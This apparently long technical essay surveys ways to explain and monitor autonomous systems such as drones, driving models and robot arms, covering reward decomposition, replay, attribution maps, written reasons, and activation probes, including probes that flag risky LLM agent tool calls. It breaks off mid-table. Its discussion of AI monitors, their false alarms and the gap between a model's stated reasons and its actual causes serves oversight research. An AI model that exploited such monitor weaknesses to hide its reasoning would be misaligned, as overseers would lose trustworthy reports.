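People often want to know why an agent did one thing *instead of* another. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the algorithm removes everything that applies equally to both actions, leaving only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. If the questioner names no alternative, the algorithm considers each possible alternative and keeps every factor that matters for at least one of them. Similarly, a tester who asked why an aircraft turned left instead of right would not be given the reasons for flying the mission. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues addressed such questions from the end users of robots in *The "Why Did You Do That?" Button*.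 However, Winikoff found no clear benefit to people from receiving explanations.

An advantage of these explanations is that they contain the goals and conditions the program used. The preferences in them are less certain, because Winikoff's basic rule infers a preference from the choice itself. If an option was available and the agent took another, the explanation lists a preference for the one it took. A program that picked at random among the available options would produce the same explanation. Designers can make the reason more precise by adding the values behind each choice to the tree, and a tester who suspects that the priorities are wrong needs those values.

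If a system explains an action by saying "Ann was not in her office," Ann may still have been there. The explanation reports what the system believed, so testers still have to check it against the facts. They also have to check the software that produces the explanations. Haugh and colleagues call systems that report their own reasons a promising approach, but say that testers still need internal measurements to verify the reports.

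### Splitting a preference into its parts

Many systems contain no tree of goals. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Porter and colleagues said in 2020 that researchers still had to work out what to record in such systems, and where. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) offers one answer.

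The program estimates Q(s,a) for each action a it could take in its current situation s. Q(s,a) is the total reward expected from taking that action now and following the program's usual policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The program then chooses the action with the highest Q. A tester who sees only that left scored 3.5 and right scored 2.0 learns which action the program chose but not why.

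Designers usually build the reward from several parts, such as a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for using fuel. *Reward decomposition* keeps these parts separate during training, so the program learns one value for each:

> Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + … + Qₙ(s,a)

Each term is the expected future reward of one type, and the program still chooses by the sum. Suppose an aircraft has to pass an obstacle and its designers have defined rewards for progress, threat and fuel. The numbers here are invented:

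| | Progress | Threat | Fuel | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Turn left | 6.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| Turn right | 7.0 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Left minus right | −1.0 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The aircraft turns left because left scores 1.5 higher than right overall. The bottom row, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a *reward difference explanation*, shows why. Left is worse by a combined 1.5 on progress and fuel but better by 3.0 on threat. If the two routes had carried equal threat, the aircraft would have turned right.

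With ten or twenty types of reward, the full row could overwhelm a reader. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. They add up all the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 1.5, then add up its advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds that total. The threat term alone exceeds it, so the short explanation is that the aircraft turned left to avoid a threat. A second set contains the main disadvantages that made those advantages necessary, in this case only progress.

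Now suppose both threat values come from a single launcher in the aircraft's world model, but the range has no launcher. The aircraft may have mistaken a parked truck for one. Without the false launcher, both threat values would be zero, left would total 5.0 and right 6.5, and the aircraft would turn right. The engineers need to fix the aircraft's perception, since its preference for avoiding launchers is reasonable. If they reduced the threat penalty to stop the needless detour, the aircraft would be less careful around real launchers.

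That calculation is only approximate because the progress and fuel values also depend on what the aircraft expects to do later, and without a launcher it might plan a different route after the turn. Testers can check more reliably by removing the launcher from the recorded world model and running the decision again. Either way, the reward terms show which belief to investigate, but testers need to compare the world model with their own record of the range to discover that the belief is false.

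If the launcher had been real, a reasoning error could still have gone unnoticed in the same row of numbers. The threat value of −4.5 is a forecast the program learned from experience, and it could be far too pessimistic even if the aircraft had located the launcher correctly.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that some training methods produce especially misleading values. An earlier method called HRA trains the part of the program that predicts each type of reward as if the program would afterwards pursue only that type. In a small simulated grid with gold, treasure, monsters and cliffs, a program trained this way stopped directly below a treasure and kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. The separate values showed why. They predicted that the program would collect the treasure later and would also collect gold after any move that kept the episode going. The program chose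 its moves by adding these predictions together, but it collected neither reward. The values did cause its choices, but they were wrong about what would follow.

The researchers' own method trains every part on the action that is best overall. They proved that the values become correct when the program can store a separate value for every situation and action and visits each of them often enough. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks that larger systems use to estimate the values. In the small grid, the network version came very close to the correct values, which the researchers could calculate. In a test of a real aircraft, they would have no correct values to compare against.

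Designers must also choose the reward types before training begins, so adding the method to a finished system means retraining it. A single "mission success" reward would give testers nothing useful to separate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that reward-based explanations may help laypeople understand how a system's objectives affect its decisions, but concludes that they need further steps before anyone can act on them. A 2025 survey with the same main title describes several projects that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. This combination matters in the phantom launcher example, where the number attached to "threat" is of limited use to engineers until they know which object produced it.

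### Secrecy, storage and unreadable software

Manufacturers may refuse to cooperate. Porter and colleagues report that the programmes they had dealt with would not tell testers how their systems made decisions or allow instruments that might reveal their algorithms. They argue that the Pentagon should secure rights to the decision software and its data, though they concede that this goes against developers' interests and that the department has historically lost such disputes. In their view, the only alternatives are exhaustive testing, which is impossible, and accepting an unknown risk.

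A buyer has other options, such as restricting the system to conditions close to those in the tests or adding an independent monitor that limits the damage from bad decisions. A developer could also keep its source code private but supply a log of detected objects, options and scores, which would be enough to locate many faults. But some manufacturers have refused even instrumentation, so a buyer who wants such a log would do well to require it in the contract before development begins.

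Recording also takes up space, weight and electrical power, which are scarce on a small aircraft. How much it takes depends greatly on what designers choose to save. One uncompressed high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour. A world model of 200 objects, with 100 bytes for each and ten updates a second, produces less than one gigabyte an hour. Designers can therefore record the world model and the decision scores continuously, and save raw images only around unusual events. However, if an aircraft mistakes a launcher for a truck and nothing unusual follows, the log will contain the word "truck" but may not contain the image that led to the mistake.

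Logging also uses processor time, so it may slightly delay the system's reactions. If engineers remove the recorder after testing, the system in service will differ from the one they tested. This is a good reason to keep at least part of the recorder in service, as Porter and colleagues recommend. They suggest recording many variables early in testing, when nobody knows which ones matter, and reducing them to a core set later. Engineers should still be able to switch the other channels back on after an accident or a software update.

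A smaller log also helps with data overload, as does showing staff only part of what the system stores. An engineer can search thousands of variables the next day, while a safety officer might need only the object that caused a turn and the system's next planned action. That short list is hard to choose in advance because an unexpected fault may involve a variable that isn't on the screen.

Some learned components, such as a network that steers directly from camera images, present a more basic problem because they have no readable variables. Designers could save every number inside such a network and still have no record of why it acted. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what testers should record in it beyond the inputs and final outputs.

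Developers can instead build a *hybrid* system, in which separate neural networks do separate jobs and pass readable results to one another. Porter and colleagues sketch a vision system in which the first network finds edges in an image. Other modules then assemble edges into corners, corners into shapes and shapes into objects. Testers can record what passes between the modules without understanding the calculations inside them. They can also feed artificial edges or shapes into a module and check its response.

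Testing each module alone would not be enough, since modules can interact in unexpected ways and an early error can grow as it passes through later modules. Porter and colleagues therefore propose testing longer and longer sequences of modules, some starting from the first module and others working back from the last.

This design may reduce performance. Porter and colleagues observe that systems built entirely from readable rules are hard to optimise and typically perform worse than neural networks, and that a single large network can be easier to optimise than a set of modules. They don't measure this loss for a hybrid design, so a programme would have to measure it on its own task. Designers must also make sure that later modules base their decisions on the readable results. If the route planner receives the camera image as well as the label "truck", it may turn in response to something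 in the image rather than the logged label.

Even a well-built hybrid system leaves part of the decision unexplained. Its log can show that the aircraft flew too close to a launcher because the classifier labelled the launcher a truck. Engineers then know which module to repair, but they can't tell from the label whether the launcher's shape, its shadow or the trees behind it misled the classifier.

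## The case for generated explanations: attribution maps, replays and stated reasons

Researchers in explainable AI think testers can get a useful explanation of a decision even when the log contains only a wrong label, such as "truck" for a missile launcher, or no label at all. A computer can vary the system's inputs and record how its outputs change, or developers can train the system to write a reason before it acts.

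The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) focuses on machine-learning models, which learn their procedures from examples. It treats conventional AI, which programmers write as steps that people can follow, as "just software" for testing purposes.

### Attribution: scoring the parts of an input

*Attribution* methods score each part of an input by how much it affected the output. For a camera image, the scores are usually shown as a coloured map over the picture. The simplest way to make this map is to cover one part of the image at a time with a grey patch, run the network again and measure how much the output changes.

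Suppose the classifier gives the launcher picture a "truck" score of 0.90 out of 1 (the numbers in this example are invented). Covering the trees behind the launcher lowers the score to 0.30, but covering the launcher leaves it at 0.90. The classifier seems to be responding to the trees. The launcher may matter too, but this test can't detect that because the trees alone are enough to produce the high score. To find out, the program has to cover the patches in combination.

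LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does this. It makes many altered copies of the picture, runs the network on each, and fits a simple *surrogate* model that imitates the network for pictures close to the original:

> explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)
>
> L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here x is the original picture, f is the network and G is the set of permitted surrogates, usually weighted sums. L adds up the surrogate's squared errors over the altered copies z. The weight πₓ(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, which makes the surrogate *local*, meaning that it has to match the network only near this picture. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation to a few patches.

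With only two patches there are four versions of the launcher picture, and no complexity penalty is needed. In this example each covered patch halves the weight:

| Trees | Launcher | Network's truck score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Covered | Visible | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Visible | Covered | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Covered | Covered | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

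The best-fitting surrogate is 0.13 + 0.70 × trees + 0.10 × launcher, where each variable is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is covered. The trees get most of the credit, and the launcher gets a little because it raises the score, but only when the trees are covered. A weighted sum can't represent that condition, so the surrogate doesn't match the network exactly.

A program can also differentiate the network instead of covering patches. It calculates ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as pixel i gets brighter, for every pixel at once. An important object can get a low score if the network's confidence score is already near its maximum, because small changes to the pixels then have little effect. A common variant, integrated gradients, reduces this problem by averaging the rates over a series of pictures that runs from a blank image to the real one.

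LIME needs only a copy of the network that accepts altered pictures and returns scores, so a manufacturer could supply one without revealing its code or weights. Differentiation needs the weights, or at least software from the manufacturer that uses them to compute the derivatives.

They also take different amounts of time. Differentiating once takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary decision, so a powerful enough computer can update the map while the system runs. A realistic picture has dozens of patches and far too many combinations to try, so LIME tries only a sample. If it runs a thousand altered copies one after another at 30 milliseconds each, the map takes half a minute, during which an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second travels 600 metres. Running the copies in parallel would be faster, but would probably have to be done on a computer on the ground rather than on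 a small aircraft.

Attribution is most useful for finding perception faults. The map can direct an engineer to the trees, but it doesn't show how the network interpreted them, and it can't show that the route planner ranked fuel above safety.

### Replay: changing one belief and deciding again

Replay can reveal a system's reasoning and priorities because it tests the decision directly. A program restores the state the system was in when it chose, removes or alters one belief, and runs the decision again. If the choice changes, that belief influenced the original decision.

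*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described Debrief, an early system that explained the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated fighter aircraft. After a mission, the user picked a statement from a summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and asked why. In the example mission, the fighter was patrolling when its radar picked up an unknown aircraft, or bogey. A surveillance aircraft confirmed that the bogey was hostile, and the fighter closed in and destroyed it with a missile.

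To prepare Debrief before the flight, developers specified which items in the pilot program's memory were relevant and which decisions users might ask about. They did not have to say how the program used those items. During the mission, Debrief recorded each of these decisions and any changes in memory since the previous one.

Debrief rebuilt the pilot program's memory from the moment of the decision and ran a copy of the program, disconnected from the simulator's sensors and controls. It first checked that the copy again chose to use its weapons. Then it removed items from memory one at a time and reran the decision each time. Removing the bogey changed the choice, so Debrief then tested the bogey's individual properties. It needed two reruns to establish that the bogey mattered and five more to find out which facts about it did. The facts that mattered included that the bogey was known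 to be hostile, that the rules of engagement permitted an attack and that the fighter had chosen a path for the interception.

The reruns also showed that the pilot would otherwise have flown towards the bogey to reduce the distance. If the user asked why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement permitted an attack, Debrief found the earlier moment when that belief arose and explained it the same way. The pilot held this belief because the bogey was hostile, the fighter had identified it electronically, and the surveillance aircraft had confirmed the identification.

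Debrief saved the results of its reruns and applied them to similar decisions, so later explanations took less work. Its explanations also left out most of the program's inner workings. A typical mission involved more than 6,000 rule firings, each a small step in the program's reasoning. Johnson thought explanations made from lists of these steps contained too much detail and too little about tactics.

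Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief. Johnson reports that they found the explanations extremely helpful for judging whether the simulated pilot behaved properly. He also reports that they often wanted to question the beliefs Debrief mentioned, so he added that kind of question. He gives no scores and no comparison with pilots who worked without Debrief, so the trial is better evidence of what experts want to ask than of how much the answers improve their judgement.

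The method can miss a cause when that cause is the absence of something. If a pilot fires because there is no friendly aircraft nearby, its memory may contain no entry about friendly aircraft, so Debrief has nothing to remove. Developers can get round this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown". Removing one item at a time can also miss a cause that has a backup. If either of two launchers would have made an aircraft turn, deleting only one leaves the turn unchanged. The program has to delete both together to show that the launchers caused the turn.

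Replay needs more access than LIME because it requires a saved state, a copy of the decision software and a way to edit the information the software acts on. It therefore partly depends on the built-in recording that supporters of the previous view want, although developers don't have to write down any reasons in advance. Many learned systems use random numbers when they choose an action. Unless the log includes those numbers, a rerun may differ from the original purely by chance.

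A network that drives directly from camera images has no separate belief to delete, so testers have to alter the scene instead. The chip maker NVIDIA used a simulator called AlpaSim for the driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). AlpaSim rebuilds a three-dimensional scene from a recorded drive and generates the images the cameras would have captured if the car had taken a slightly different path. Because these images can contain errors, the researchers left out any event that occurred after the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path. Removing a whole vehicle would require still more invented imagery.

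Debrief ran its experiments after the mission. A ground computer could in principle run them during a test if the aircraft transmitted its state, and seven reruns of a fast program might take less than a second. But each rerun of a slow planner takes as long as the original decision, and altering a video scene takes even longer, so replay will usually have to wait until after the test.

### Stated reasons: models that write before they act

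Some recent driving and robot models produce a reason in words as part of making a decision. These *vision-language-action models* are networks that take in images and text and can produce both text and movements.

The model in *Alpamayo-R1* processes camera images and then the car's recent motion, writes a reason, and then produces a path for the next six seconds. In a road test, it produced reasons at a junction as it slowed for a red light, waited, and turned when the light changed. The main network writes the reason a fragment at a time, as a chatbot writes an answer. A smaller network then produces the path by refining random numbers over several steps into a series of accelerations and curves. At each step, it uses the values the main network computed for the images, motion and reason.

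The path can therefore depend on the written reason, but the design doesn't force it to, because the smaller network also has the information from the images. The text could mention a pedestrian while the car is braking for a cyclist the text leaves out. Testers could check for this with a form of replay in which they keep the images and random numbers the same, substitute a different reason and see whether the path changes.

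To teach the model to write reasons, NVIDIA's team assembled 700,000 video segments in which a vehicle made a clear driving decision. Annotators first watched the two seconds before the decision and listed the things that might have influenced it, such as a stopped car ahead or a red light. Then they watched the next six seconds, chose what the vehicle did from a fixed list (for example, yielding or changing lane), and wrote a sentence linking the decision to items they had already listed. This order stopped them from citing something the driver could not yet have seen. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the material, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure.

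These labels are careful guesses, because the annotator did not drive the car and can't know whether the driver slowed for the stopped car or for something else in view. The model learns from the labels what a sensible reason for each manoeuvre looks like.

A second round of training then rewards the model for three things. Another AI model compares the first model's reason with the reference text and marks it from 0 to 5. A simple program gives 1 if the behaviour described in the reason matches the planned path in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The third reward is for a path that is smooth, avoids collisions and stays close to what the expert driver did.

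Agreement between text and path fell when the team rewarded good reasons alone, and the matching check raised it. But the check covers only what the car does. If the text reads "slowing for the pedestrian" and the car slows, the model gets the full score even if it slowed for a parked van.

Generating a written reason slows each decision. On the NVIDIA processor that the team used, a decision took 99 milliseconds with a reason of 40 text fragments and 29 milliseconds without one. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. The full 99 milliseconds is still just within the 100 that the researchers give as the usual limit for driving, so the text can be available during a test, slightly before the car acts on the plan.

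Writing out reasons may improve the car's driving. On difficult recorded scenes, a version that wrote reasons predicted the driver's path with a 12 per cent smaller error than one trained on the same scenes without reasons. In 75 simulated scenarios, it left the road in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the version without reasons. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, which is well within the margin of error.

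Testers need to check which model is driving. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1, a ten-billion-parameter model, in January 2026. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), it is a teacher from which developers can derive smaller models, and it is not meant to run in the vehicle. If a carmaker derives a small model that writes no text and then uses Alpamayo 1 to generate comments on its driving, those comments are post-hoc explanations of another system's decisions.

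NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a later model that does run on board. It has two billion parameters and saves computing power by writing a reason only when one is needed. This makes sense for a product but is awkward for testers. If the model misclassifies a hazard as harmless, it may treat the scene as routine and write nothing, just when staff would most want an explanation.

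Google DeepMind's robotics team uses text differently in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). Its action model writes a short note, adds it to its own input and then moves. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot was packing objects into a bag. Its notes gave the next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, then described how the arm would move. When a water bottle slipped from the right hand and landed near the left, the next note was to pick it up with the left hand.

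Such notes let a person predict what the robot will do. The team says this improves safety and trust, but supports the claim with examples, not measurements. In the terms of the Navy's aircraft example, the notes state the robot's intent but not its motivation. They specify that the left hand will pick up the bottle, but the reader has to work out that the robot switched hands because the bottle had landed closer to the left one. The robot can also act with the notes switched off, but it then makes less progress on tasks with several steps. Writing the notes therefore evidently affects what the robot does, though this doesn't prove that every movement follows from the note before it.

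Words and action are more closely connected when one model gives another its instructions. In the full system, a planning model asked to pack a suitcase for London looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then tells the action model to pack the rain jacket. Testers can read that instruction, just as they could read the messages between modules of a hybrid system, and if it is wrong, they know the fault is in the planning. The team sorted its failures in this way. With its own planning model, 9 per cent of sub-tasks failed because of a bad plan or instruction, 4 per cent because the system misjudged whether a step was finished, and 9 per cent because the robot carried out the step badly. With a general-purpose model as the planner, planning failures rose to 25.5 per cent.

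### Using an explanation as a lead

The strongest practical argument for generated explanations is that testers can use many of them on existing systems. An evaluator who receives a finished classifier without its source code can still cover parts of the input images and see how the output changes. Stated reasons are an exception, because a model that doesn't already write them needs further training, which changes the system somewhat.

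A separate program can also give reasons in words for parts whose workings nobody can interpret. In *How We Test Self-Driving Cars* (Gilpin), each part of a car has its own monitor, which turns the part's output into a simple description and checks it against a database of common-sense facts. Another program, the synthesizer, reconciles the monitors' conclusions, putting passenger safety before comfort and efficiency. Applied to the Uber crash, it discounts the vision system because its labels were inconsistent, and accepts evidence from the lidar, a laser scanner, that a large object was moving across the street. It recommends that the car swerve and slow down. Staff can ask the synthesizer what supports a conclusion or what would have changed it. The answers explain the synthesizer's conclusions, but they explain what the car did only if the car follows the synthesizer's advice.

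Generated explanations can also use the tester's vocabulary. The Naval Reserve pilots could question Debrief about bogeys and rules of engagement without learning how the software worked. Debrief's English was its weakest part, but Johnson found that the pilots hardly minded as long as they could follow the simulated pilot's reasoning.

Defenders can argue that generated explanations are useful even when some are wrong. In the launcher example, the map suggests that the classifier associates trees with trucks. Engineers can check whether most of the trucks in the training pictures stood in woodland, then photograph a launcher on open ground. If the classifier still labels it a truck, they have spent an afternoon ruling out one cause. Without the map, they might have spent longer deciding what to try first.

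This defence works best in the laboratory, where a second experiment is easy to run. A repeat flight uses up range time, and a misleading explanation could lead the team to investigate the wrong fault for several flights. A safety officer watching the aircraft bank towards a boundary can't run a second experiment before deciding whether to stop the test.

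## The case for reading a neural network's internal activity as it runs

A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no list of objects to log, and it may not output written reasons for its commands. It does compute activations, often millions of numbers for each image, before the vehicle steers. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks therefore argue that a monitor for a learned system should read the system's activations. Such a monitor could raise an alert while there is still time to intervene. It can also require little extra computation, because the network computes the activations anyway.

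In a conference paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Gopinath, Lungeanu and Mangal proposed extracting task-specific features from a network's activations and linking them to the system's high-level requirements. The aim was to let engineers test and debug the network more like ordinary software.

A screen connected to such a monitor could show three kinds of message: a forecast ("This will probably fail"), a description of part of the network's state ("The feature for trees is active"), and an explanation of the action ("It is turning left because it values fuel above safety"). A safety officer may need only the forecast, but an engineer who has to repair the software needs the explanation. The description helps the engineer only if the feature influenced the action.

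### Building a linear probe

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. Suppose engineers want a warning whenever a drone's network is about to make a hazardous choice. They first fly several hundred runs in a simulator or on a range. At each decision, they save the activations from one layer (one stage of the network's calculation) as a list, h, of perhaps 4,000 numbers. They label the decision 1 if a hazard followed within ten seconds and 0 if not.

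They then fit the probe:

> p = sigmoid(w · h + b)
>
> sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w contains one weight for each activation, and w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Adding b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A fitting program adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels, without changing the drone's network. For example, if there are only two activations, 2.0 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5 and −1.0, and b is −1.0, the total is 1.5 and p is about 0.82.

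Next, the engineers choose a threshold using runs that the fitting program never saw. They have to set aside whole runs, because two moments half a second apart in the same run are nearly identical. If they can accept false alarms on 2 per cent of safe decisions, they set the threshold at the value of p that 2 per cent of the safe decisions in those runs exceed. A lower threshold would catch more hazards but also cause more false alarms.

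During operation, the monitor copies the activations at each decision, calculates p and raises an alert if p is above the threshold. This takes about 4,000 multiplications, which is negligible compared with the computation in a large network.

If most of the hazardous runs took place at dusk, a probe may learn to detect dusk instead of the hazard. Engineers also have to refit it whenever they retrain the network, since the same activation may then represent something else. They need access to the network's internals, which manufacturers often refuse. Even a very good probe of this kind produces only a forecast, because a reader can't tell from its 4,000 weights what in the scene raised the number.

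### Splitting activations into features

The weights are hard to interpret partly because a single activation usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers called *features*, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

> z = φ(W₁h + b₁)
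>
> ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The features are z, and the reconstruction is ĥ. The function φ sets most features to zero. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping the number of active features small. The autoencoder may have 100,000 features but can use only a few dozen at a time, so each one tends to represent something fairly specific.

To label a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. If a feature responds most to a pine forest, a tree-lined road and a hedge, they might call it "trees". A language model often writes the label. Either way, the label is a guess, so researchers should test it on new examples, including some that seem to fit the label but don't activate the feature. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so a monitor that reads only the features misses some of the information in the activations.

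### Probes on an agent's tool calls

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used sparse autoencoders and probes to monitor software agents. Both work at the bank Barclays, where an agent might place a trade or send instructions to a client. They wanted to know whether they could use a model's activations to predict, before each step, if the step needs a software tool and how risky the tool call will be.

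Tatsat and Shater used two language models with publicly available weights, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and a set of multi-step tasks that NVIDIA had assembled to train models to use tools. For each step, they gave the model only what came before it. They averaged the activations over the last 32 text fragments, ran them through existing autoencoders for several layers, and fitted two probes to the resulting features. One predicted whether the step needed a tool, according to the dataset's reference answer. The other predicted whether the tool call was low, medium or high risk. They assigned the risk levels by keyword. Looking something up was low risk, writing a file was medium, and logging in, sending a message or running commands was high.

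They also fitted probes directly to the activations, without an autoencoder. The table shows how often each method was right on tasks the probes had not seen. The last row is based on the number of low-risk calls in the feature probes' test data.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool needed, probe on features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, probe on raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
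| Risk level, probe on features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, probe on raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Risk level, always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and the tool-need probes clearly beat chance. The risk results are weaker than they look because the feature probes barely beat a rule that calls everything low risk. That rule would never catch a dangerous call, though, while the GPT-OSS probe caught 49 of 69. Using features instead of raw activations lowered tool-need scores by 6 to 10 percentage points. Tatsat and Shater accept this loss because they want auditors to be able to trace a warning to particular features.

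It isn't clear how much an auditor would learn. The strongest features for tool need had labels such as "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language", and one of Gemma's responded to common words and punctuation. The risk features make more sense, since many concern passwords and logins, but an auditor who read the conversation would already know it was about passwords. Tatsat and Shater treat the labels as aids to interpretation, not definitive names.

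They also set the most important features to zero and ran the tool-need probe again. Removing ten features changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer in four of ten cases, while removing 200 changed Gemma's in only one of ten. This shows which features the probe relies on, but not whether the agent relies on them, because they didn't change the agent's own calculation.

When the researchers replayed 760 recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34 per cent of the steps that needed one. The most useful result is that the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. The activations therefore often contained evidence that a step needed a tool even when the model did not call one, and an operator could use this mismatch as a warning. But in the main test the probe also flagged 23 per cent of the steps that needed no tool, so an operator would get many false alarms.

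The researchers then tried the probes, without adjusting them, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate set of test tasks. The tool-need probe matched the reference answers on 88 per cent of steps for GPT-OSS and 78 per cent for Gemma. The risk probe matched them less than half the time. In one share-trading task, it rated all five steps high risk, including looking up an order and checking an account. A team that moved this monitor to a new set of tools would at least have to recalibrate it.

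All these tests used recorded tasks. The probes read each model's state just before a step, as they would in deployment, but the researchers did not use them to block or approve a live agent's calls.

### BetterNet and a satellite's pointing

In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) tested an activation monitor on data from a real flight. The system under test was a neural network that steered a shoebox-sized satellite. It was trained by reinforcement learning to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

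The monitor, BetterNet, is a statistical model that relates the network's activations to a performance measure that engineers choose. The team fitted it to simulated runs, and it uses the current activations to estimate the probability that the controller will meet both pointing requirements. It also calculates an outlier score, which rises when the activations differ from those in the simulations. Staff need both values because the probability estimate may be worthless in an unfamiliar situation.

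During the flight, the Sun moved towards the direction the sensor was supposed to point. The network turned the satellite away, and at about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30 degrees off target. BetterNet's predicted performance had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. The outlier score stayed low throughout, which suggests the simulations had covered this kind of situation.

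Six minutes of warning is useful, but in this case the controller was working properly. When the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target direction, no sensor position can satisfy both requirements, so abandoning the target to protect the sensor was the correct response. An operator who saw only the falling forecast might have switched to a backup controller for no benefit. To recognize that the network was behaving properly, the operator would need the reason for the predicted drop in performance, which BetterNet doesn't provide.

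The Sun's path is also predictable, so a simple geometric calculation might have given the same warning without access to the network. Hobbs and colleagues report no comparison with such a method. They describe one scenario and give no rates of missed or false alarms. They fitted BetterNet on the ground and evaluated it on the flight data. They don't report that it ran on the satellite or that anyone used its warning during the flight.

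In their wider design, the monitor works alongside runtime assurance. A forecast of a poor outcome could prompt a switch to a simpler controller, and a separate guardrail would enforce the hard limits regardless of the forecast. This division seems sensible because a mistaken forecast would not remove the protection against pointing at the Sun.

### Failure detectors for robots

The largest body of evidence on failure forecasts comes from robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These models often fail at unfamiliar tasks, so researchers can collect many failures without waiting for an accident.

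In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) wanted one detector that would work across many tasks, including tasks it was not trained on. They noticed that activations from failing runs tended to cluster even when the tasks differed. In one run, the activations moved into this "failure zone" after the robot dropped a pot.

The detector reads the model's last layer. One version uses a small network to score each moment between 0 and 1, and adds up the scores as the run continues. Another uses a network with a memory of earlier moments. Both learn from whole runs labeled as successes or failures, so nobody has to identify the moment when things went wrong.

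Gu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by *conformal prediction*. They use the scores recorded over the course of successful runs to set an upper limit that varies over time, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs, such as 5 per cent, should ever cross it. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the limit, which is least certain on a new task.

The researchers compared detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Chance is 50 per cent. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, SAFE averaged 78 per cent and the best alternative 74 per cent. On familiar tasks the gap was only one point, and the best alternative simply measured how closely the activations resembled those of earlier failures and successes. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the activations,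 with SAFE's training adding a little more.

The team also recorded a real arm doing 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each, and SAFE again scored best. Reading the activations added less than a millisecond to each decision. In the team's examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or let an object slip. A person watching could see that too, but a detector that registers a missed grasp can still stop the robot before it starts the next step.

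Failures are harder to collect from a more reliable system, and some are too dangerous to cause on purpose. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, therefore trained a linear probe on successful runs only. It estimates how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and the monitor compares the estimate with the usual pace:

> score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average duration)

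If a task usually takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10. If the probe reads 0.8 at that point, the score is 0.3, and the monitor raises an alert if the score is above its threshold. The monitor does not flag robots that are ahead of schedule, but it may flag a slow robot that is working correctly.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 79 per cent in simulation and 78 per cent on real robots. In their simulated comparison, SAFE reached 93 per cent on whole runs after training on an extra 300 failures, so leaving failures out of the training data may reduce accuracy somewhat.

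Other detectors that need no examples of failure look for activations unlike those of past successes. In the same comparison, one of these scored 90 per cent on tasks it had seen but 63 per cent on unfamiliar ones, while SAFE fell only from 93 to 90 per cent. A detector that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure is poorly suited to a general-purpose robot, which will often meet something new and handle it well. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also points out that some failures begin with inconsistent actions while the scene looks normal. Its detector therefore checks both how unfamiliar the activations are and whether each new movement plan agrees with the previous one.

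### When most alerts are false

These scores come from datasets in which failures are common. Half of Bhardwaj and colleagues' test runs were failures, for example. When a system seldom fails, most of the same detector's alarms can be false.

Suppose one decision in 1,000 is hazardous, and a probe detects 95 per cent of hazardous decisions and gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of safe ones. In 100,000 decisions, the results would be:

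| | Alert | No alert | Total |
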